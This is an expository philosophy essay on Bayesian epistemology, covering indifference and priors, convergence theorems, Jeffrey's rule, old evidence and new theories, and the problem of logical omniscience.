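Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* describes the best-known objection to the principle of indifference, van Fraassen's cube factory. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm, and nothing else is known about them. If we spread credence evenly over the possible lengths, the probability that the next cube will have a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But a cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1 cm³, and the possible volumes range from 0 to 8 cm³, so if we spread credence evenly over the volumes, the probability is 1/8. Nobody can coherently have both credences, because they are about the same cubes.

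The philosopher Roger White replied that the fault may lie in our assumptions about the evidence rather than in the principle of indifference. The principle requires equal credences only where the evidence is really symmetrical, and he argued that the evidence can't be symmetrical both between equal ranges of length and between equal ranges of volume. This may save the principle from contradiction, but it doesn't tell us which symmetry to accept.

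Harold Jeffreys and Jaynes looked for priors that don't depend on the choice of units or coordinates. For a quantity like length, such a prior gives equal credence to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. If a square has a side between 1 and 4 cm, a side of 1 to 2 cm is then as probable as one of 2 to 4 cm, so each has a probability of 1/2. Working with areas gives the same answer, because the area is as likely to be between 1 and 4 cm² as between 4 and 16 cm². The method fails for the cube factory, whose range starts at zero. Sides of 1 to 2 cm, 1/2 to 1 cm, 1/4 to 1/2 cm and so on would all need the same credence, and infinitely many equal credences can't add up to 1.

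### Maximum entropy

The principle of indifference gives no guidance to someone who has some relevant information but not enough to fix a probability for each possibility. Jaynes generalized it for such cases. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally probable. Jaynes's principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the information. Suppose we know only that the expected result of rolling a die is 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The maximum-entropy distribution makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it, so the probabilities rise from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six. Many other distributions average 4.5. One gives half the probability to a four and half to a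 five, but nothing we know justifies ruling out the other four faces.

When we know only the list of possibilities, the maximum entropy principle reduces to the principle of indifference and has the same weakness. Maximizing entropy over the lengths of the cubes gives a probability of 1/2, while using their volumes gives 1/8. For continuous quantities, Jaynes proposed measuring entropy relative to a reference distribution, which makes the answer the same for lengths and volumes. But we still have to choose the reference distribution, which represents what a person should believe before having any information.

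### A flat prior with strong consequences

In statistics, people often try to avoid bias with a flat prior, which treats all values of an unknown quantity as equally probable. In a blog post, *What's wrong with Bayes*, the statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example of how this can go wrong. A study estimates that a treatment's effect is one standard error above zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on the estimate, which gives an 84% probability that the effect is positive. So the researcher should offer odds of 5 to 1 on a positive effect, although random error alone often produces an estimate this large. Gelman thinks anyone who regularly made such bets would soon go bankrupt.

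In the comments, he blames the flat prior because it makes very large effects quite likely. For example, a prior spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000 standard errors gives a 95% probability to effects larger than 50 standard errors in either direction. If past experience suggests that effects are usually small, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero might be more suitable. If its standard deviation is half a standard error, the probability of a positive effect comes out at about 67%, or odds of 2 to 1.

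One reader defended the original odds with the example of a precise gauge. Someone measures an object that looks about an inch long, and the gauge reads an inch plus one standard error. Nobody can see such a small difference by eye, so odds of 5 to 1 that the object is longer than an inch seem fair. The same flat prior can be sensible for a gauge but foolish for a medical trial, and we can judge that only from what we know about gauges and trials.

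In *Objections to Bayesian statistics*, Gelman (2008) has an imagined critic quote a dilemma from the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg. If the prior is weak, why use it? If it is strong, why collect new data? And if it is in between, Ehrenberg thought, Bayesians avoid the issue. The treatment example answers the first question, since even a weak prior affects the odds. But priors usually fall in between, and the researcher then has to defend a particular one.

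### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for every hypothesis that a computer could express. The prior comes from tossing a coin to choose each bit of a program for a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other if it has the right program. A given program of *n* bits then has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program is 1,024 times as probable as a 20-bit one. The prior probability of some data is the total probability of all programs whose output begins with those data, and a person predicts what comes next by conditionalizing on them. This prior favours simple hypotheses without excluding any computable one. Hutter (2005) explains in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that its predictions rapidly approach the true probabilities if those are computable.

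The length of a program depends on the machine, though. On most machines, "print black forever" is shorter than "print black a hundred times, then white forever". But someone could build a machine with a short instruction for the second, and anyone who measured program length on that machine would expect what Sam expects. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, acknowledge that for any short series of data and any continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation.

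The usual reply is that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why this is true of prediction. If a computable rule produces a sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. Translating programs for another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, so switching machines changes this limit only by a constant, though the constant may be enormous. If the shortest program on some machine is more than a million bits long, the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer than a million mistakes. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data, so that the sequence is never short. This is sensible, but it only works if we already have a great deal of relevant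 knowledge.

The problem is worse for someone who also has to act. Leike and Hutter consider an idealized agent that has a prior of this kind over possible environments and chooses actions to maximize its expected rewards. For any computable way of behaving, some choice of machine makes the agent nearly certain that deviating would mean receiving no rewards ever again. Unless the agent already expects very little reward from continuing, it never deviates and so never finds out that it was wrong. An agent that predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong may keep doing so forever, though it would do better by guessing at random.

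Nobody has found a principled way to exclude such machines. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the probabilities he needed turned out not to exist. Averaging over machines doesn't help either, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that averaging over all universal machines leaves the same class of possible priors. The philosopher Sven Neth raises another problem in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, and no computable approximation to it behaves the same way in the long run. So anyone who uses an approximation can't appeal to the long run to excuse their choice of machine.

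### When evidence overwhelms the prior

Subjective Bayesians also argue that differences in priors fade in the long run, and they have theorems to support this. Suppose two doctors use the screening test that multiplies the odds of disease by ten. One starts with a credence of 1% in disease and the other with 50%. After one positive result, their credences are 9.2% and 91%. After five independent positive results, they are 99.9% and 99.999%, and the difference hardly matters. On this view, science is objective because shared evidence brings people with different priors closer to agreement.

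Suppose that one of the hypotheses considered is true, and that an endless supply of data would tell them apart. In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under mild technical conditions, the posterior then almost surely concentrates around the true hypothesis, except perhaps when that hypothesis belongs to a set whose total prior probability is zero. The first assumption fails when every hypothesis considered is false. The second fails if, for example, we want to know from a series of tosses whether a coin is a nickel or a dime.

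In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if Ann gives zero probability to everything that Ben gives zero probability to, she should be certain that their probabilities for all future events will become and stay as close as you like as they both see more of the same data. If they give zero probability to exactly the same things, both should be certain of this. In *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) contrast this with a weaker kind of agreement, introduced by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which people come to agree only about the next observation.

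The condition about zero probabilities is stricter than it looks. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair, while Ben considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the coin is fair, Ben's forecast for the next toss will approach Ann's 50%. But Ben gave zero probability to the coin's being exactly fair, so he will always give zero probability to the claim that the proportion of heads tends to exactly one half, while Ann will always be certain of it.

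The theorems also put no limit on how much evidence it might take to correct a prior. Sam will give up his odd hypothesis if raven 101 is black, but someone who expects the colour to change after a million ravens will have no reason to reconsider. For any amount of evidence, there is a coherent prior that it won't correct. This matters because scientists have to decide what to believe with the data they have.

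The philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman raised another objection, which Nielsen discusses in *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity*. The theorems show that Bayesians are certain their opinions will converge, but not that the opinions will in fact converge. The cases where they don't have zero probability under the person's own prior, so someone who was certain from the start that a coin lands heads a third of the time is as sure of convergence as everyone else.

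### Posteriors that converge on falsehoods

For a coin, a die or anything else with finitely many outcomes, only dogmatic people will fail to learn the true chances. The statistician David Freedman proved in 1963 that the posterior will concentrate around the true chances as long as the prior gives some probability to every range of values around them, however narrow.

Problems with infinitely many outcomes are different, because describing the chances takes an infinite list of numbers. Freedman showed that for any true hypothesis about such chances and any false one, there is a prior that gives some probability to every region around the true hypothesis but leads to ever greater confidence in the false one. He and Persi Diaconis later showed that such failures are widespread in infinite-dimensional problems. Good priors exist for these problems, but spreading credence widely isn't enough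 to find one.

*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a forum post by a statistician, describes a more practical form of the problem. Suppose researchers want to know what proportion of cancer patients survive, and they find that 80 of the 100 patients in their sample survived. The obvious estimate is about 80%. But if they use a flexible prior on which a patient's chance of survival can vary almost freely with thousands of biological measurements, they learn little from the sample about patients unlike those in it, and their estimate stays close to 50%. It would eventually reach the truth, but extremely slowly. They could fix this by giving the overall survival rate a prior of its own. The author worries that the same problem arises for other questions, such as the survival rate among patients picked out by some complicated formula, and that nobody can prepare a prior for every such question.

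Diaconis and Freedman asked which hypotheses Bayesian updating would identify if they were true. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, offer an answer for priors that a computer could calculate. Under certain conditions, updating succeeds if the truth is "random" relative to the prior, meaning that no computable test of a specified kind would flag it as an atypical draw from that prior. This makes Doob's unspecified exceptions much more definite, but a scientist can't use it to determine whether the truth is one of them.

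### Are Bayesians too confident?

Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians ("orgulity" means pride). Suppose someone sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic. Any finite string of digits is consistent with both answers, so it seems reasonable to stay open-minded, in the sense that further digits could always raise one's credence in "periodic" above 50% or lower it below 50%.

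But some sequences would keep such a person changing their mind forever. Such a sequence starts with digits that bring the credence above 50%, continues with digits that bring it below, and repeats. Since the person is open-minded, there is always a suitable continuation. Someone who isn't open-minded will also be wrong about infinitely many sequences. Belot doesn't blame Bayesians for failing, since non-Bayesian methods have the same problem. He objects that Bayesians must give zero probability to never finding the answer.

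Belot adds that for open-minded people, failure is typical, in a sense taken from topology. In a game where two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence, a property is typical if the second player can always make sure that the finished sequence has it. The second player can easily keep an open-minded person changing their mind. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that this standard defeats itself, because it requires extreme opinions. For example, the second player can also add long runs of ones and then longer runs of zeros, so that the proportion of ones never settles down. Someone who used the standard as a guide to belief would have to be sure that proportions don't settle down. This is a good reply to the claim about typical sequences, but it doesn't affect Belot's other point, that every prior fails on infinitely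 many sequences and gives them a total probability of zero.

In 2015 Simon Huttegger argued in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that most of the worry disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations instead of an infinite one. A Bayesian can doubt that they will have the right answer after seeing a million digits. But then the theorems also give less support to the hope that evidence will make priors irrelevant.

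Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that the theorems rely on countable additivity, which extends the third axiom of probability to infinitely many propositions. Bayesians who reject this extension can doubt that they will converge on the truth. They have some reason to reject it, because the betting argument for it needs infinitely many bets, and the story of Eve and the apple suggests that a rational person can lose by taking infinitely many bets. However, *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that Elga's response allows people to have credences that they should expect to mislead them, and that calling such credences modest is odd.

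The most recent reply, *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando 2025), again concerns people whose credences a computer could calculate. Such people are guaranteed to converge on the truth for exactly the algorithmically random sequences, meaning those with no computable peculiarity to which the person's credences give zero probability. This gives a principled account of which sequences are exceptions to the guarantee. But whether a sequence counts as random depends on the person's own credences, so data that are ordinary for one person can be an exception for another.

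## Uncertain evidence, old evidence and new theories

The convergence theorems assume that people learn each observation for certain, that they didn't already know it, and that they thought of the true hypothesis before the data came in. Ordinary learning often violates these assumptions. A glimpse in bad light may leave a person certain of nothing. A physicist can become more confident in a theory by thinking about data that everyone has known for decades. And sometimes somebody proposes a theory to which nobody had assigned any credence, even a low one. Conditionalization as it stands doesn't cover these cases, and each has led some Bayesians to change the rule.

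### A glimpse by candlelight

Jeffrey described a man who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, but he knows it could be blue, or even violet. Since he isn't certain of any colour, he has nothing to conditionalize on. Jeffrey proposed that the man keep his credences *given* each colour, and average them using his new credences in the colours. In general, let E₁, …, Eₙ be possibilities of which exactly one is true. If an experience directly changes a person's credences in them from P(Eᵢ) to P′(Eᵢ), the new credence in any proposition X should be

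P′(X) = P(X | E₁) × P′(E₁) + … + P(X | Eₙ) × P′(Eₙ).

Let X be the proposition that the cloth will sell tomorrow. The man thinks violet cloth sells best:

| | Green | Blue | Violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before the glimpse | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Credence after the glimpse | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Credence in a sale, given the colour | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Before the glimpse, his credence in a sale was 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.56. Afterwards it was 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.42. If the glimpse had made him certain that the cloth was green, the rule would have given 0.40, as conditionalization does.

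Unlike conditionalization, Jeffrey's rule can give different results when the same inputs arrive in a different order. Suppose one glance takes the man's credence in green from 0.3 to 0.7, and a second takes it to 0.5. If the two numbers had come in the reverse order, he would have ended at 0.7 instead of 0.5. The philosopher Hartry Field suggested in 1978 describing each glance instead by how much it multiplies the odds. The first glance multiplies the odds on green by about 5.4 and the second by about 0.43, and in either order the man ends at 0.5. On this view, the 0.7 depended on both the first glance and the man's starting credence.

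A stricter Bayesian could then say that the man has simply conditionalized on the proposition that the cloth looked a certain way, which was 5.4 times as probable if the cloth was green. Jaynes dismissed Jeffrey's rule as "ad hockery". Jeffrey answered that the man may have no words for exactly how the cloth looked, and no earlier credence that it would look that way. This seems true of most perception.

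A harder problem is that Jeffrey's rule holds fixed some credences that should change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Jonathan Weisberg. Someone sees a jelly bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. If she then learned that the lighting was tricky, she would become less confident again, though learning this before she looked would not have changed her opinion of the bean's colour. Jeffrey's rule can't produce this change if "red" and "not red" are the only possibilities in the formula. Before she looked, she thought tricky lighting was equally probable whether or not the bean was red. The rule preserves those conditional credences, so the lighting must still be irrelevant to the colour after she looks. She could get the right result by dividing the possibilities more finely, into red with tricky lighting, red with normal lighting and so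 on. But then she has to solve most of the problem herself, by working out how the look of the bean should affect her credence in each combination.

Jeffrey called his wider view radical probabilism. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had written that "if anything is to be probable then something must be certain", and Jeffrey replied that probabilities need no foundation in certainty. His view is attractive partly because it lets people take back what they have learned. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so a man who had conditionalized on "the cloth is green" could not change his mind after seeing it in daylight. In its broadest form, radical probabilism doesn't require even Jeffrey's rule, and a person may adopt new coherent credences without being able to name the evidence that prompted them.

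This flexibility weakens the theory as a standard of good reasoning. Jeffrey's rule takes the 0.70 credence in green as given, so someone who jumped to 0.99 after the same glimpse would also obey it. The doctor alarmed by a positive test could even use the rule to defend her jump to 50%, by claiming that the experience directly changed her credence in disease. To criticize her, we need a view about which experiences justify which changes, and neither the rule nor the probability axioms provide one.

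### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, moves slowly around the sun. In the mid-nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. In November 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity accounts for the difference, which made him more confident in his theory. Physicists still count Mercury's orbit among the best evidence for the theory.

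Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that Bayesians can't explain this. If Einstein was already certain of the anomaly E, then Cr(E) = 1, and Cr(E | H) = 1 as well for his theory H. Bayes' theorem then gives

Cr(H | E) = 1 × Cr(H) / 1 = Cr(H).

Conditionalizing on E removes the possibilities in which E is false, but Einstein was already certain of the anomaly, so he had none left to remove. Even if he had been only 99.9% certain of it and his credence in relativity had been 10%, conditionalizing on the anomaly would have raised that credence only to 10.01%.

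The Stanford Encyclopedia separates Glymour's version of the problem, which is about what it means for evidence to confirm a theory, from Earman's, which is about conditionalization itself. Einstein made no new observations while calculating. Taken literally, conditionalization doesn't apply without new evidence, so it would allow him to change his credences in any way at all. Bayesians usually avoid this by treating "no new evidence" as learning a trivial truth, which should leave his credences unchanged. But then the rule forbids Einstein's increase in confidence, which was surely reasonable.

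### What Einstein would have thought

A natural reply is to use the credence that Einstein would have had in the anomaly if he hadn't known about it. We routinely do this with coins. When three tosses give two heads and a tail, we test whether the coin is fair by asking how probable that result was before the tosses, even though we are now certain of it.

Glymour objects that scientists did not become certain of Mercury's anomaly at a single moment. Simon Newcomb recalculated the anomaly around 1890 and got a substantially larger figure than Le Verrier. Both men had used an approximation that nobody had proved sound, so the anomaly could have been a mathematical error. That remained a possibility until 1912, when Eric Doolittle got nearly the same figure as Newcomb by a different method. Confidence in the anomaly grew over decades, so it isn't clear which year's credence to use. Physicists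 can also judge how well Mercury's orbit supports relativity without knowing any of this history.

Glymour did find a procedure that avoids incoherence. First use Jeffrey's rule to lower the credence in the anomaly to its earlier value, and then conditionalize on the anomaly. Suppose a physicist is 10% confident of relativity, and thinks that before Le Verrier she would have been 20% confident that Mercury moves this way. The first step lowers her credence in relativity to 2%, and the second brings it back to about 10%. The fivefold rise is a sensible measure of how strongly the orbit supports the theory. But she finishes where she began, so the procedure can't explain why anybody would become more confident in 1915. (It also requires her to be slightly less than certain of the anomaly, because Jeffrey's rule can't lower a credence of 1.)

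Garber makes the same distinction in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. He accepts that some account of what people would have thought can explain why old data still count in favour of a theory. But Einstein's confidence did rise, and to explain that we need something he actually learned.

### Learning what a theory implies

Garber suggests that what supported general relativity was the discovery that it implies the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Einstein would have learned nothing from this if he had built the theory to fit the orbit. He could discover it only because he could write down a theory without seeing all its consequences. Probabilism seems to rule this out, since it requires certainty about every logical truth. Garber thinks this requirement is absurd, and that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not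 knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress.

Suppose, then, that Einstein was 30% confident of his theory before he did the calculation. He might have thought the theory was 80% likely to yield the right figure for Mercury if it was true, but only 20% likely if it was false, since a false theory would match the figure only by luck. When he found that it did match, his confidence should have risen to about 63%. This is an ordinary use of Bayes' theorem, except that what he learned was a mathematical fact.

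Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, attacks this solution. Garber treats "the theory implies the data" as a simple sentence with no internal structure, so that it can have a credence below 1 without breaking the probability axioms. Howson calls this selective blindness, because a person may then have to be certain of one logical implication while remaining unsure of another with the same form. He also finds it bizarre that a truth of pure mathematics should confirm a theory about planets. On Garber's account, Einstein and nearly all physicists since have been wrong to say that Mercury's motion confirmed relativity.

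Howson's solution is to treat a probability as a measure of how strongly some stated information supports a claim, rather than as one person's current opinion. On this objective view, which he takes from Jeffreys and Jaynes, we can leave Mercury's orbit out of that information even if everyone knows about it. The observed orbit was certain if relativity was true and extremely improbable on the only rival theory, so it strongly favours relativity. Jefferys (2003), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, also denies there is a real problem and accuses Glymour of an elementary error.

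Howson is right that the orbit is the evidence. But he grants that Einstein almost certainly became more confident because he discovered that his theory predicted the orbit, and someone who already knew all the consequences of their theories could not have made that discovery. So a Bayesian who wants to explain good scientific reasoning, as well as which evidence supports which theories, still needs an account of how people learn logical facts.

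Even such an account would face a difficulty, which Earman illustrated with a physics student. The first thing she hears about general relativity is that it explains Mercury's orbit. She forms a credence in the new theory and becomes less confident in Newton's. She can't have done this by conditionalizing on that logical fact, because before the lesson she had no credence in it at all.

### Theories nobody has thought of

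Conditionalization only rescales credences, so it can never raise one from zero. A theory that nobody has thought of doesn't even have a credence of zero, because it isn't among the possibilities people assign credence to. Glymour considers the reply that an ideal Bayesian would never meet a new theory, but thinks it misses the point. Bayesians hope to explain scientific reasoning by treating good scientists as approximately ideal, and good scientists meet new theories all the time.

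The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that people should reserve some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the theories I have thought of". When someone proposes a new theory, it can take its credence from the catch-all. But Bayes' theorem also needs the catch-all's likelihood, which is hard to estimate. In the case of Mercury's extra motion, this is the probability of that motion if the truth was some theory that nobody had yet imagined.

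Suppose an astronomer gives 60% to theory A, 30% to theory B and 10% to the catch-all, the hypothesis that both are wrong. She then makes an observation that had a probability of 1% under A and 2% under B. A and B are now equally probable, however probable the observation was under the catch-all. But if that probability was 0.1%, her credence in the catch-all should fall below 1%, and if it was 50%, her credence should rise to about 81%. She can therefore compare A with B, but she can't calculate how confident to be in either without knowing how probable the observation was under the catch-all.

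de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all. She points out that people can know a good deal about a hypothesis without being able to describe it in detail. Imagine someone who has never heard of short stories and receives a wrapped book. If the giver loves experimental literature, it is reasonable to think that the book is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Physicists who know how many successful theories have collapsed can similarly be confident that today's will too. Many ordinary hypotheses are also hard to assess. A person with no training who hears that there are two candidate theories of fundamental physics may understand them no better than "something else".

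These examples show that it can be reasonable to have a credence in the catch-all. They are less helpful for setting its likelihood, because a history of failed theories gives little idea of how far Mercury's orbit should turn each century if the next theory is true. Conditionalization also doesn't determine how much of the catch-all's credence a new theory should receive when somebody proposes it.

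Other philosophers drop the catch-all and treat all credences as conditional on the theories under consideration. Someone who thinks one theory half as probable as its only rival gives it 1/3 *supposing that one of the two is true*. When a third theory appears, the ratio 1 : 2 becomes 1 : 2 : x, and the first theory's share falls to 1/(3 + x). Earman's student could reason this way when she lowers her credence in Newton's theory. Earman objected that people who have to act need credences that don't depend on such suppositions. Savage, however, thought real decisions always rely on simplifying assumptions like these.

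### Keeping the old ratios

*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), derives a similar rule from axioms about choice. The rule adds new possibilities and lowers the credences in all the old ones by the same proportion, the reverse of conditionalization, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest. One of their examples is Columbus, who could have foreseen losing his ships, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. If his credences in the first three outcomes were 20%, 30% and 50%, and he then gave 40% to the new continent, the others would become 12%, 18% and 30%. The rule preserves the ratios between the old credences, but it doesn't determine how much credence the new continent should get.

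Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In their example, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. He should now think an affair less likely *relative to* an ordinary friendship, because a party would explain why two friends were meeting in secret.

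The same can happen when a person only divides old possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, a filmgoer knows that tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects the language to be easy. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

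Defenders of the rule could say that she is only correcting careless reasoning, since she knew about the owner all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have made the inference before she thought of the language as something that varies. Another defence is that she first adds the new possibilities, keeping the old ratios, and then learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens at the second step that she could learn from.

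The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a simpler counterexample. Someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives 50% each to "heads", "tails" and "lion". She then becomes aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If "heads", "tails" and "lion" stay equally probable, Stonehenge gets a probability of zero. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from Mahtani's cases that people must work out how their old propositions relate to the new possibilities before any rule can extend their credences to those possibilities.

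Steele and Stefánsson accept that the old ratios should stay the same when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old possibilities compare. This seems right, but it makes the rule much less useful. To know whether the rule applies, a person must first judge what the new idea is evidence for, which is often the main thing in dispute in science.

### Theories that are partly true

Richard Ngo took the criticism further in 2024, arguing that credences are the wrong way to assess most scientific theories, including those people have already thought of. Credences concern whether a proposition is *true*, but good theories are usually false. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so physicists don't expect it to be exactly right. Newton's theory isn't exactly right either. A physicist who gives both theories a credence near zero hasn't expressed her knowledge that relativity is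 much closer to the truth.

For this reason Ngo thinks people should reason with models, and should judge each model as a whole by how close it comes to the truth. "The Earth is a sphere" is roughly true, and "all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre" is exactly true. But together they imply that the Earth has no mountains. Someone who treats the sphere as a model can accept that conclusion within the model, and use the model for astronomy but not for planning a skiing holiday.

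Ngo adds that Bayesians misdescribe the work of science. They measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. He argues that if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit about how to combine relativity with quantum mechanics, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. They haven't, he thinks, because most of the work is constructing a good theory at all. He sees Bayesianism as a special case, suited to problems where people have already listed the hypotheses and only one of them is exactly true. He admitted that he couldn't define degrees of truth, but returned to the problem with a proposal in 2026.

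John Wentworth, who had proved the toy coherence theorem, replied that degrees of truth are a step in the wrong direction. If Ngo says there is a shop 500 metres from his house, the useful thing to know is how many metres off he might be. Likewise, "there's water in the fridge" can refer to a bottle of water or include the water inside an aubergine. A listener has to work out which meaning the speaker intended, not how true the sentence is. A Bayesian can include the intended meaning as an unknown in a larger probabilistic model, and can compare whole models by how well they predict.

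Ngo objected that there may be no intended meaning to discover. A friend who says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as human. Wentworth answered that a model can contain quantities that remain uncertain even when every physical fact is known. In a simple model of a gas, for example, the temperature determines the distribution of the particles' speeds, but someone who knew the speed of every particle would still be slightly unsure of the temperature.

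Wentworth is more convincing than Ngo on vague and approximate statements. A person can replace the belief that the Earth is a sphere with near certainty that every point on its surface is within half a per cent of the average distance from its centre. That statement is true, even allowing for mountains. But someone has to think of it and decide that half a per cent is close enough for the purpose. Wentworth says that Bayesianism offers little or no guidance on how to solve such problems, and claims only that it doesn't hinder solving them. This is enough to defend Bayesian methods against Ngo, but it doesn't support the exclusivity thesis, because building a good model is part of reasoning well and needs standards that conditionalization doesn't provide.

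## Credences about logic and mathematics

Einstein could learn something about Mercury by calculating only because he didn't already know everything his theory implied. But the axioms of probability require a person to be certain of every logical truth, and at least as confident of a theorem as of the assumptions it follows from, even if nobody has found a proof.

### Why coherence requires omniscience

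Suppose A implies B. Then the possibilities where B is true include all those where A is true, and perhaps some others. By the third axiom,

Cr(B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B and not-A).

By the first axiom, the last term is never negative, so Cr(B) is at least as high as Cr(A). Since a truth of logic holds in every possibility, the second axiom gives it a credence of 1. Philosophers call this certainty about every logical truth "logical omniscience."

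The derivation also applies to mathematics, because theorems follow from axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a coherent person must be at least as sure of this as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more serious case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with its AI model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Suppose that in 2025 a number theorist, Vera, was certain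 of the axioms of mathematics and 95% confident of the hypothesis. Since Alpöge's proof derives the hypothesis from those axioms, her only coherent credence in it was 1, even though nobody had the proof yet. Her doubt was therefore incoherent, as was that of every other mathematician who trusted the axioms but wasn't sure of the hypothesis. By this standard, someone who became certain of the hypothesis because of a dream had a better credence in it than Vera did.

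Anyone with the proof in 2025 could have made a sure profit by paying her $95 for a ticket worth $100 if the hypothesis was true. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. But Lewis's version of the betting argument excluded bookmakers who know more than the bettor. That exclusion is reasonable here, because nobody in 2025 knew which side of the bet was safe.

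Vera's uncertainty also differs from uncertainty about a coin. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we can't work it out by thinking. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we can become certain of the output just by thinking. Conditionalization is a rule for the first kind of uncertainty, and a coherent person would never have the second kind.

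### Weaker norms

The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for people with limited powers of reasoning. Hacking proposed another in 1967. On his view, a person has to respect only the logical relations they know about. Vera must be certain of the Riemann hypothesis once she knows that it follows from the axioms, but she may doubt it until then.

This matches how people usually judge mathematicians, but it leaves a great deal undecided. Before the proof, Hacking's norm would have allowed Vera a credence of 1% or 95%, even though mathematicians had plenty of evidence for the hypothesis. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Hacking's norm doesn't determine how much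 more confident they should be, because Zhang's theorem neither implies nor refutes the conjecture.

The weaker norm can also give people a reason not to think. Suppose a man is certain that a program will output 0 when given 7, and also certain that it will output 1. He breaks no rule as long as he hasn't noticed that the two claims conflict, so he can stay blameless by never comparing them.

### An ideal to approach

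Bayesians can reply that an ideal nobody can reach may still be worth approaching. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, argues that such an ideal matters if it lets us tell better approximations from worse ones. He compares coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe can turn a perfect cylinder, but a machinist can try to get closer to one, and closer parts generally work better.

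To apply this to credences, we need a measure of incoherence and a reason to think that less of it is better. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, considers several measures, including the loss a bookmaker could guarantee and the distance to the nearest coherent credences. On either measure Nora, who had credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, is only mildly incoherent. If she moved halfway to the nearest coherent pair, to 0.7375 and 0.2875, she would lose $2.50 instead of $5 on the bookmaker's two tickets, and her Brier score would improve by about 0.0009 whether or not A is true.

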